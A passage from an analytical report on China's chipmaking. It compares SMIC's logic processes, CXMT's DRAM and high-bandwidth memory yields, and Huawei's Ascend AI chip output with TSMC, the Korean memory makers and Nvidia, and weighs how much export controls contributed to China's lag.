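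Either way, demand exceeds supply. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 wafers of 7 nm- and 5 nm-class output within one or two years. For comparison, TSMC's capacity for 2 nm alone was heading for 100,000 wafers a month in August (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026).

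### N+4 and N+5

Ahmad and Wagner also sketched how SMIC could go further without EUV. These are their projections and not SMIC's announced plans.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (MTr/mm²) | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 (projected) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 | Intel 18A with its larger, faster cells |

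For N+4, SMIC would return to four M0 wires per cell and place the two kinds of transistor in each cell closer together, as Intel and TSMC have done in later processes. The shorter cell would need an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, which requires quadruple patterning. M1 would probably require it too, unless SMIC gave up its three-to-two ratio, which would make routing harder. Intel achieved a gate pitch of 54 nm without EUV, so each change is plausible by itself. Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less room for error.

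N+5 would require SMIC to move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to thin the wafer until it reached the underside of the transistors, then align new contacts with features on the other side. This would make the wiring on the front less crowded, and some pitches could become looser. But SMIC would have to learn a new set of steps, and Ahmad and Wagner do not expect the result to compete on cost. Huawei hopes to avoid the problem by stacking layers of logic.

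Forecasts about SMIC have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2020, Caixin's analysts expected it to retreat from advanced chips. Three years later, Patel and colleagues predicted that N+3 would be a "true 5nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre by 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time, but its density was at least 13% below that figure.

### Export controls or know-how?

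SMIC's record before 2019 helps separate the two causes. *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that Chinese chipmakers had cut their lag from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) put the lag at one to two years, with SMIC making 65 nm chips and American firms 45 nm ones. This estimate was generous, because Intel had been selling 65 nm chips since early 2006.

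Foreign companies supplied much of what SMIC needed to catch up. In 2006 Chinese chipmakers spent nearly 97% of their equipment budgets on foreign machines. IBM licensed its 45 nm process to SMIC in December 2007, and engineers from both companies worked on the transfer. Within a year SMIC (2008) announced a first working batch, three weeks after TSMC (2008) announced volume production at 40 nm. A first working batch is still far from volume production, and SMIC was four years behind TSMC at both 28 nm and 14 nm.

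Export controls existed in those years, but GAO found in 2002 that American agencies approved most exports of chipmaking equipment to China, even though their stated practice was to keep the country two generations behind. Between 2002 and 2007 they granted 1,466 licences for such equipment and materials. The controls can therefore explain little of the four-year lag. SMIC's finances explain some of it, because the company lost money every year from 2005 to 2009 and also had to pay TSMC. Companies that faced no such controls also fell behind. UMC of Taiwan reached volume production at 14 nm in 2017, according to EqualOcean's *Life after TSMC*, two years after TSMC's 16 nm process and two years before SMIC.

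SMIC's N+2 came five years after TSMC's N7 mainly because SMIC started late and lacked experience. The lack of EUV cannot explain the lag, since TSMC and Intel also made 7 nm chips with DUV alone, as Dick James of TechInsights notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. Patel and colleagues say SMIC used the same series of ASML machines that TSMC had used to expand N7 production to more than 100,000 wafers a month. They allege that SMIC bought other tools for 28 nm production and diverted them to 7 nm. The 2020 blacklisting probably delayed SMIC somewhat.

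EUV matters much more after N+2. TSMC introduced EUV between N7 and N5 and raised its density by about 50% in two years. Without EUV, SMIC gained only 22% in the two years between N+2 and N+3. If it had matched TSMC's gain, N+3 would have been as dense as N5, and the lag would have stayed at five years instead of growing to six. If N+4 takes another two years, SMIC will reach N5's density in late 2027, more than seven years after TSMC.

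When N+3 appeared, SMIC was about six years behind TSMC. Roughly four of those years predated the controls, and perhaps one or two resulted from them. This estimate assumes that SMIC would otherwise have stayed about four or five years behind. Liang's team seemed to be gaining on TSMC around 2020, so with EUV it might have narrowed the gap further, in which case the controls account for more of the lag. But the controls also gave SMIC its most important customer, Huawei, which had been the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first two for N5. Huawei had little reason to help SMIC until the United States cut it off from TSMC. According to the CSIS account of Huawei's return to advanced phones, the American measures of 2018 and 2019 also made self-sufficiency in chips a top national priority for China.

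### SMIC's process moves to Hua Hong

By June 2026 SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its main domestic competitor, Hua Hong Group. Ahmad and Wagner write that the government required it to do so. The licences went to Huali (HLMC), the group's contract chipmaker, whose most advanced fab makes 22 nm and 28 nm chips. According to DV Hardware, TSMC pursued a suspected leak of its 28 nm secrets to Huali in the 2010s.

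Reuters reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai with Huawei's help. Its sources said research began in 2025 and Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The AI chip designer Biren was already using the line to make prototypes. Reuters could not determine where the process came from or how good its yields were. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* described it as plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process.

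If the plan works, Huali will have gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in about two years. SMIC took about six years to get from 28 nm to N+1 and eight to get to N+2. TSMC's transfer to Arizona was similarly fast, and the receiving fab there also started with a process that already worked. Huali's task may be harder if it uses Chinese machines where SMIC uses foreign ones, because it would have to find new settings for them. A source told Reuters that Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, had supported Huali's research. SMIC's own progress may slow if engineers who could be developing N+4 have to help a competitor with N+2.

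The licence makes the know-how harder to contain, though it does not give China a more advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions aimed at SMIC alone become less effective once other fabs can run its processes. The US government seems to have reached the same conclusion. In May 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Commerce Department had sent "is-informed" letters to several large toolmakers to target Hua Hong's 7 nm production. Such letters impose export licence requirements on particular sales without a new public rule.

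## High-bandwidth memory: CXMT's attempt to follow Samsung and SK Hynix

China has moved faster in memory than in logic chips. CXMT started in 2016, sixteen years after SMIC, and by 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, roughly three to five years behind the leaders in process technology. It has had much more trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. Only 20 to 30% of its most advanced HBM was usable in October 2026, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

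### Why AI chips need stacked memory

A processor has to wait whenever its memory cannot deliver data fast enough. To produce each token, a language model reads every parameter it uses from memory. For DeepSeek-V3 that means 37 billion parameters, or 37 GB at one byte each. Memory that delivers 4,000 GB a second, somewhat more than an H100 gets from its HBM, could supply those 37 GB about 108 times a second. A single module of ordinary DDR5 memory delivers about 50 GB a second and could supply them little more than once. (In practice, operators spread such a model over several chips and serve many users with each read, but slow memory still leaves processors idle.)

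HBM is fast because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the processor. The research group Epoch AI explains that both sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which holds far more connections than a circuit board can. Space beside the processor is scarce, so memory makers stack their dies:

1. A fab makes wafers of DRAM dies. Etching tools cut deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition tools fill them with copper. These "through-silicon vias" will carry signals and power between layers.
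2. Electrical tests identify the dies that work.
3. A machine glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it from the back until it is about 50 micrometres thick, less than the width of a typical human hair.
4. Another machine cuts the wafer into dies, which chip and crack easily at this thickness.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die that communicates with the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.
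6. The plant fills the gaps between the layers and tests the finished stack.

High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because thin dies warp, heat builds up inside the stack, and one bad joint can break a connection. Stacks with more dies are harder still because industry standards limit the total height, so each die has to be thinner.

Export controls cover only some of the machines used for stacking. According to Epoch AI, the United States restricts the deposition tools that fill the holes and Lam Research's etchers, but not Tokyo Electron's. It places few limits on grinding machines and none on cutting machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the controls also cover advanced bonding machines for HBM3, but that CXMT could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. A lack of machines is therefore a weaker explanation for trouble with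 stacking than with lithography.

### The arithmetic of stacking

Losses compound over the layers of a stack as they do over the steps of a chip process, so if each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers has a yield of p^n.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

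If one layer of a twelve-layer stack fails, the manufacturer may have to discard eleven good dies. For 90% of these stacks to work, the success rate per layer must be about 99.1%.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass their tests and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. CXMT has to test the dies before stacking them, because otherwise only about two stacks in 10,000 would contain eight good ones.

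An assembly yield of 70% over eight layers corresponds to a success rate of 95.6% per layer. At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. These are a model's assumptions, not measurements, but they agree well with the yields that Reuters' sources gave four months later for the next generation, HBM3E.

CXMT loses more in making the dies, 65% of which fail, than in stacking them, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, who nevertheless call stacking the main obstacle. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter performance requirements, so a process that is good enough for laptop memory can still have a low yield for HBM.

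### CXMT's start with Qimonda's technology

Zhu Yiming, founder of the memory-chip designer GigaDevice, started CXMT with the city government of Hefei. Wang and colleagues report that Hefei's investment companies paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025, when it still had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Unlike HSMC in Wuhan, CXMT had a founder who had already built a successful chip company and local backers who kept paying.

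GigaDevice had never made DRAM, so CXMT had to get the technology elsewhere. Much of it came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Polaris, a patent company, bought roughly 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 for about €30 million, and licensed many of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

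The most valuable design in this collection was the buried wordline. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor opens or closes the path to it. Qimonda sank the transistor's gate into a trench instead of running it across the surface. This reduced the cell's area by 25%, from 8F² to 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can make. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all use buried wordlines today.

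Qimonda's version was for a 46 nm process, and CXMT had to shrink it to below 20 nm. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and could advise on which of the old design choices to keep. Ping Er-xuan had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials, and other engineers came from South Korea and Taiwan. Wang and colleagues think these people mattered more than the documents for everything CXMT did after its start. The timing of the patent licence fits that view. CXMT was already selling DRAM when it got the licence in December 2019, so it probably gained more protection from lawsuits than technical knowledge.

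### The Korean cases over Samsung's process

South Korean prosecutors say CXMT also used a stolen Samsung process. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing 18 nm DRAM and in 2016 became the first company to make it. 채 (2026) describes the cases in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, drawing on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. CXMT offered Samsung's engineers at least twice their old salaries after tax. Some of them joined a fertiliser company on paper, and CXMT's executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung.

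Investigators say an engineer surnamed Park copied details of the process by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before he left Samsung. CXMT's own recipe was poor then. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards.

| Defendant or suspect | Role at CXMT | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | first head of development | convicted and sentenced to seven years, cut to six on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
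| Jeon | equipment investment | sentenced to seven years in April 2026; now admits guilt on appeal |
| Yang and two members of his team | second head of development and staff | indicted in October 2025 |
| Park | process engineer | wanted by Interpol and in hiding in China; not tried |

The Supreme Court objected that the lower court in Kim's case had not ruled separately on obtaining the secrets, using them and passing them on. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that his original sentence also included a fine of 200 million won.

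Jeon denied the charges throughout his trial, then changed his account. He testified that he was "100%" certain the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment for a production line all at once. He said no company would do that without a recipe it knew would work. Jeon was inferring this from CXMT's behaviour, and he was seeking a lighter sentence. Most of the other defendants say that they did not know anyone had taken the recipe illegally, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. Those convicted are individuals, and Jeon's testimony is not a finding against CXMT.

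If the prosecutors are right, the notes helped CXMT but did not let it catch up quickly. CXMT began selling DRAM from a 19 nm process in 2019 and reached volume production at 18 nm in 2023, seven years after Samsung. The notes covered 615 steps in twelve pages, or about 50 steps a page, which is enough room for the order of the steps and a few settings. Engineers who had worked on the original process could fill in some of the rest, as TSMC's former staff had done at SMIC.

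Korean authorities also said the leak helped prepare the way for China's HBM, Reuters reported after Jeon's conviction. An 18 nm recipe would be useful for making the dies, but much less so for thinning, stacking and bonding them.

### CXMT's ordinary memory in late 2026

DRAM makers call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. According to measurements posted on the industry forum SemiWiki, CXMT's fourth-generation process, G4, is 16 nm, level with the leaders' 1z. The post puts CXMT three years behind, counting from 2021, when the leaders began making comparable DDR5 chips. The lag is about five years if counted from the leaders' first 1z chips in 2019.

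CXMT announced in September 2026 that its next process, G5, had entered mass production. Zhang and Tao (2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*) report that G5 uses quadruple patterning to reach a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in the active areas of the memory cells. The company says G5 gives at least 50% more dies per wafer than its previous platform, G4 (Nordqvist, 2026, *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*). That is plausible, because G4's half-pitch was 14.9 nm, and if every dimension of the cell shrank in the same proportion, about 55% more cells would fit in the same area.

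CXMT also claims that G5 is comparable with the most advanced processes in mass production (Li, 2026, *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough*). This looks too generous, since Wang and colleagues rank G5 with 1a, which the leaders introduced in 2021. Scaling G4's 16 nm by the change in half-pitch gives about 12.8 nm, which is between 1a and 1b. The leaders began making 1b in 2022 and 2023 and have since moved on to 1c. Still, G5 came sooner than expected. In early 2025, DIGITIMES cited a TechInsights forecast that it would only reach sample production in the second half of 2026.

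CXMT is much closer to its competitors in production capacity. Wang and colleagues expected it to be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with 385,000 at Micron, 595,000 at SK Hynix and 720,000 at Samsung. They forecast 420,000 for CXMT a year later and 500,000 by the end of 2028, as a new site in Shanghai starts up.

CXMT's profits don't reliably show how advanced its technology is. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, because AI had caused a worldwide memory shortage. That quarter, its shipments grew 11% while its prices rose about 57%. Wang and colleagues estimate that it still spends over 30% more than the leaders to make each bit of DDR5.

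### HBM3E at a yield of 20 to 30%

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Reuters added in late October that the company had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Customers received a standard version and one modified to improve yield. A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

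SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is less than three years behind, judging by product name. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which dates from 2022. That would put CXMT over four years behind. CXMT has also yet to show that it can make HBM in quantity. Samsung was selling the next generation, HBM4, by July 2026.

At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as a competitor with a yield of 70% to get the same number of good ones. CXMT expects to charge more than foreign suppliers. Chinese designers may pay anyway, because smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price.

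HBM is also currently a poor use of CXMT's wafers. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides over three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a much higher margin. In its application for a stock market listing, CXMT proposed spending 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and DRAM research without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to make much more HBM, partly because they assume the government will insist.

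Samsung's experience suggests that better equipment alone would not solve CXMT's problems. Samsung had EUV machines and had made memory for decades, yet Nvidia reportedly did not approve Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E until September 2025, a year after SK Hynix had begun making its own in volume.

### The stockpile

Samsung's difficulty in selling HBM to Western chip designers helped China. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks to Chinese customers instead. It shipped about 7 million of these between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the compliance deadline on 31 December. China acquired about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which uses eight stacks.

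In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that it would run out in 2026. Its estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, then subtracts the memory in the roughly 910,000 chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, assuming that a fifth of packages fail. That leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, or 430,000 if Huawei used smuggled HBM in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

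The number of AI chips that China produced in these years is therefore poor evidence of its ability to make HBM. Wang and colleagues also describe intermediaries who smuggle HBM into China in partly assembled modules, from which Chinese companies can recover it. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the smuggled quantity "highly speculative".

### How fast could Chinese supply grow?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. The estimates leave out the stockpile and smuggling. They start from SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM:

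| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, and that yield improves over time. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, will produce a tenth as much as CXMT and that all of it will go to Huawei. It assumes Nvidia gets 52% of world HBM output in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

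The result depends heavily on the wafer forecast. If CXMT's capacity grows steadily between those year-end figures, about 9,000 wafers a month go into chips finished in 2026 and about 60,000 into chips finished in 2028. That is almost a sevenfold increase, and the gap shrinks by about the same factor because the expected gains in yield roughly offset the growth in Nvidia's supply and the decline in Huawei's share. If CXMT used half as many wafers as forecast, the gap in 2028 would be about 22-fold.

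The starting point may also be too favourable to China. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 include enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Huawei chips with four stacks each, or almost a million stacks. That is hard to reconcile with CXMT's plan for only limited production of HBM3E at the end of the year. Some of the difference could be older or custom memory, since Huawei ships HBM under its own name and, as Downing notes, has not named the source.

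Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much HBM wafer capacity by 2030 as at the end of 2026. Until then, memory will probably limit Huawei's AI chip output more than SMIC's capacity does.

### Why ordinary memory moved faster than logic

CXMT's lag of three to five years is only somewhat shorter than SMIC's lag of about six, but the two companies differ much more in how their capacity compares with that of foreign competitors. CXMT has nearly as much wafer capacity as Micron, while SMIC's capacity for advanced logic is a small fraction of TSMC's.

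This is partly because memory chips are standard products, as Wong and Plummer suggested. Caixin Global (2025) cites an analyst who said CXMT's DDR5 met mainstream performance benchmarks even though its manufacturing process was behind. Chinese module makers were already putting domestic DDR5 chips into server memory by May 2026 (Liu, *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production*). By contrast, a company that moves a processor from TSMC to SMIC has to redesign it. Easy sales gave CXMT production experience, but standardization can't be the whole explanation, because HBM also follows industry standards and CXMT still has trouble making it.

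DRAM also needs EUV less than logic does. Most of a memory die is the same cell repeated billions of times in straight rows. This layout suits multi-patterning and needs fewer of the irregular cuts that make multi-patterning so expensive in logic. Micron made both 1a and 1b without EUV, so the lack of EUV cannot explain why CXMT was five years late with G4. So far, CXMT's lag has not grown the way SMIC's did after N+2. DRAM's lower need for EUV may not last, since all three leading manufacturers use it for 1c.

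Memory makers can also tolerate more flaws, because a DRAM die has spare rows and columns of cells that the factory can switch in to replace faulty ones. This helps a newcomer whose process still produces many defects.

Recruitment is a weaker explanation for the difference, because SMIC also hired experienced teams. Both companies would probably have moved more slowly without them. But a new team may be at less of a disadvantage in memory than in foundry work. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM usually helped little with the next, while the later study of foundries found that some experience carried over.

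Access to equipment probably matters more. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese rival of CXMT, also started in 2016 with state money and recruited engineers. In October 2018 the United States put Jinhua on its Entity List, after accusing it of stealing Micron's secrets. American toolmakers withdrew their staff, its partner UMC stopped helping, and its plans for volume production stalled. (A US court acquitted Jinhua in 2024.) CXMT was still not on the list in September 2025. Patel and colleagues say it stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it parts of the manufacturing process. Jinhua lost its technology partner as well as its suppliers, so we can't tell how much the loss of equipment alone set it back. But CXMT still depends on foreign tools. Tom's Hardware judged that losing them and their maintenance would slow its expansion and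 could hurt its yields, and that switching to Chinese machines would take years.

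## Huawei's Ascend chips: the manufacturing gap measured in computing power

The AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will probably have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Both shortfalls come largely from manufacturing, because SMIC's transistors are half as dense as those in Nvidia's newest chips and Chinese companies make little high-bandwidth memory. Yet by December 2026 DeepSeek was using Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, to run one of its models for large numbers of customers.

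### The foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, relied heavily on foreign factories. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took several samples apart and found processor dies from TSMC and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

US rules had barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, so Huawei bought them through intermediaries. The best known is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which has denied doing any business with Huawei. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and estimates that it bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Sophgo's dies matched those in the Ascend 910B, an earlier Huawei chip. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo and reported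 the matter to the authorities. TSMC says it complied with the rules, but it could face a fine of more than $1 billion.

US officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies this way (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Together, these chips need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages fail. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered both years' production, though SMIC also made some and nobody outside Huawei knows how many came from each company.

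In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chip production, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At the time, Huawei was still relying on its stock of foreign dies and memory. The Ascend 910C is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make, though it is good evidence that Huawei can design AI chips. Its 16-bit speed is 76% of an H100's on paper, but DeepSeek's tests found about 60% in practice.

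### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 went into mass production in early 2026 and depends much more on SMIC. It has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, whereas the 910C has two of about 665 mm². The 950's total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, is about 8,000, compared with 12,000 for the 910C and 15,800 for the H100. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire thinks this apparent step backwards could mean that Chinese fabs are struggling to make powerful AI chips.

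Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. The table estimates yield for both die sizes as exp(−D × A), where D is the defect density and A is the die area. The defect densities of 0.05 and 0.2 are illustrative, and 0.14 is the unconfirmed figure for SMIC's N+2 process in 2023.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 665 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Extra working silicon per wafer from the smaller die |
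|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 72% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.14 | 39% | 57% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% | 70% |

A fab gains more from shrinking its dies when its process causes many defects. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's larger dies or 140 of the Ascend 950's smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, that yields enough working dies for about ten 910Cs or 31 Ascend 950s. Each 950 has only two thirds of a 910C's computing power, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

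The 950 also improves on the 910C in ways that the export measure doesn't capture. It can calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format DeepSeek uses in training, and Huawei devoted some of the die to circuits that make the chip easier to program. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, uses about a third as much energy per token as the 910C.

Huawei sells two versions of the 950 because it is short of HBM. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on fast memory. The 950PR is for the first stage, and its memory delivers 1.6 TB a second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is probably closer to the cheaper kind used in phones, partly because in an image of the chip it seems to be too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The 950DT is for the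 second stage, and its memory delivers 4 TB a second.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. It reached the Huawei figure by working out how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. The last column of the table multiplies the number of each chip by its speed relative to an H100.

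| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | probably not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest | 160,000 |

The column adds up to 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia's chips are mostly from its two newest generations, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, and average almost four H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's.

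At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share rises only to 6%. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, and the smuggling estimate is speculative. Leaving out the doubtful 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM lowers the share only to 3.3%. H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. The shares would be higher for memory bandwidth, at 1.4% and 3.2%, because Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less in memory bandwidth than in computing power.

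Huawei needs relatively little of SMIC's capacity. If a wafer provides enough dies for 31 Ascend 950s, as in the example above, Huawei needs fewer than 3,000 wafers a month for all the 950s in the table, not counting packaging losses. Even the lowest estimate of China's advanced capacity in early 2026 was several times that.

McGuire's forecasts start from assumptions about Huawei's total output instead of its memory supply. They give similar shares:

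| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 chips, under 3% of Nvidia's computing power | 1 million chips | 2 million chips, 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips, 5% | 2 million chips, 4% | 4 million chips, 2% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips, under 4% | – |

McGuire described his high case for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but it matches both Epoch AI's later figure and the one Patel and colleagues published three months earlier. His middle case was therefore too low. The high case supports his main point even better, however, because Huawei's share falls in it while its output grows fivefold. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, which is a reason to check his numbers. Epoch AI's agreement with him is useful but not fully independent, since he and Epoch AI both rely on the companies' published plans.

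### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, supplied by Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The data centre had cost about $6.4 billion by then.

| Date | Buildings in use | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
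| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projection) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The researchers worked mainly from satellite photographs. They counted a building as running once it looked complete and its cooling fans showed the coloured smears that moving objects leave in such images. They estimated the building's power from its cooling equipment, then used that estimate and company announcements to work out how many chips it could run. The dates are probably more reliable than the computing power figures, because the photographs don't show the chips.

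According to McGuire, the largest data centre in operation at the end of 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so Horinger had less than a third as much computing power almost a year later. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it will produce Horinger's total computing power about every 31 hours.

### Linking more chips together

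Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. The chip speeds that Blablová and Rahman list add up to 289 quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second for the CloudMatrix and 162 quadrillion for 72 of Nvidia's B200s. Huawei thus gets 1.8 times the speed from more than five times as many chips. The 910C also does about half as many calculations per unit of energy as the B200.

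By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its name for such systems, to over 370 customers (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). Its next design links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s.

At that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. Epoch AI says the design joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have a short, fast connection, but data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei advertises 1 TB a second per chip in each direction, which is how fast a chip can put data into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly, but Huawei has not published measurements of any difference.

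Software can avoid much of this traffic. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's suits a large system because each chip can hold a few of the experts, and the messages between them are small. Linking can therefore make weak chips more useful, but Huawei can still build only as many systems as its chip supply allows. McGuire calculates that even in his high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems or about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks.

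### Larger packages

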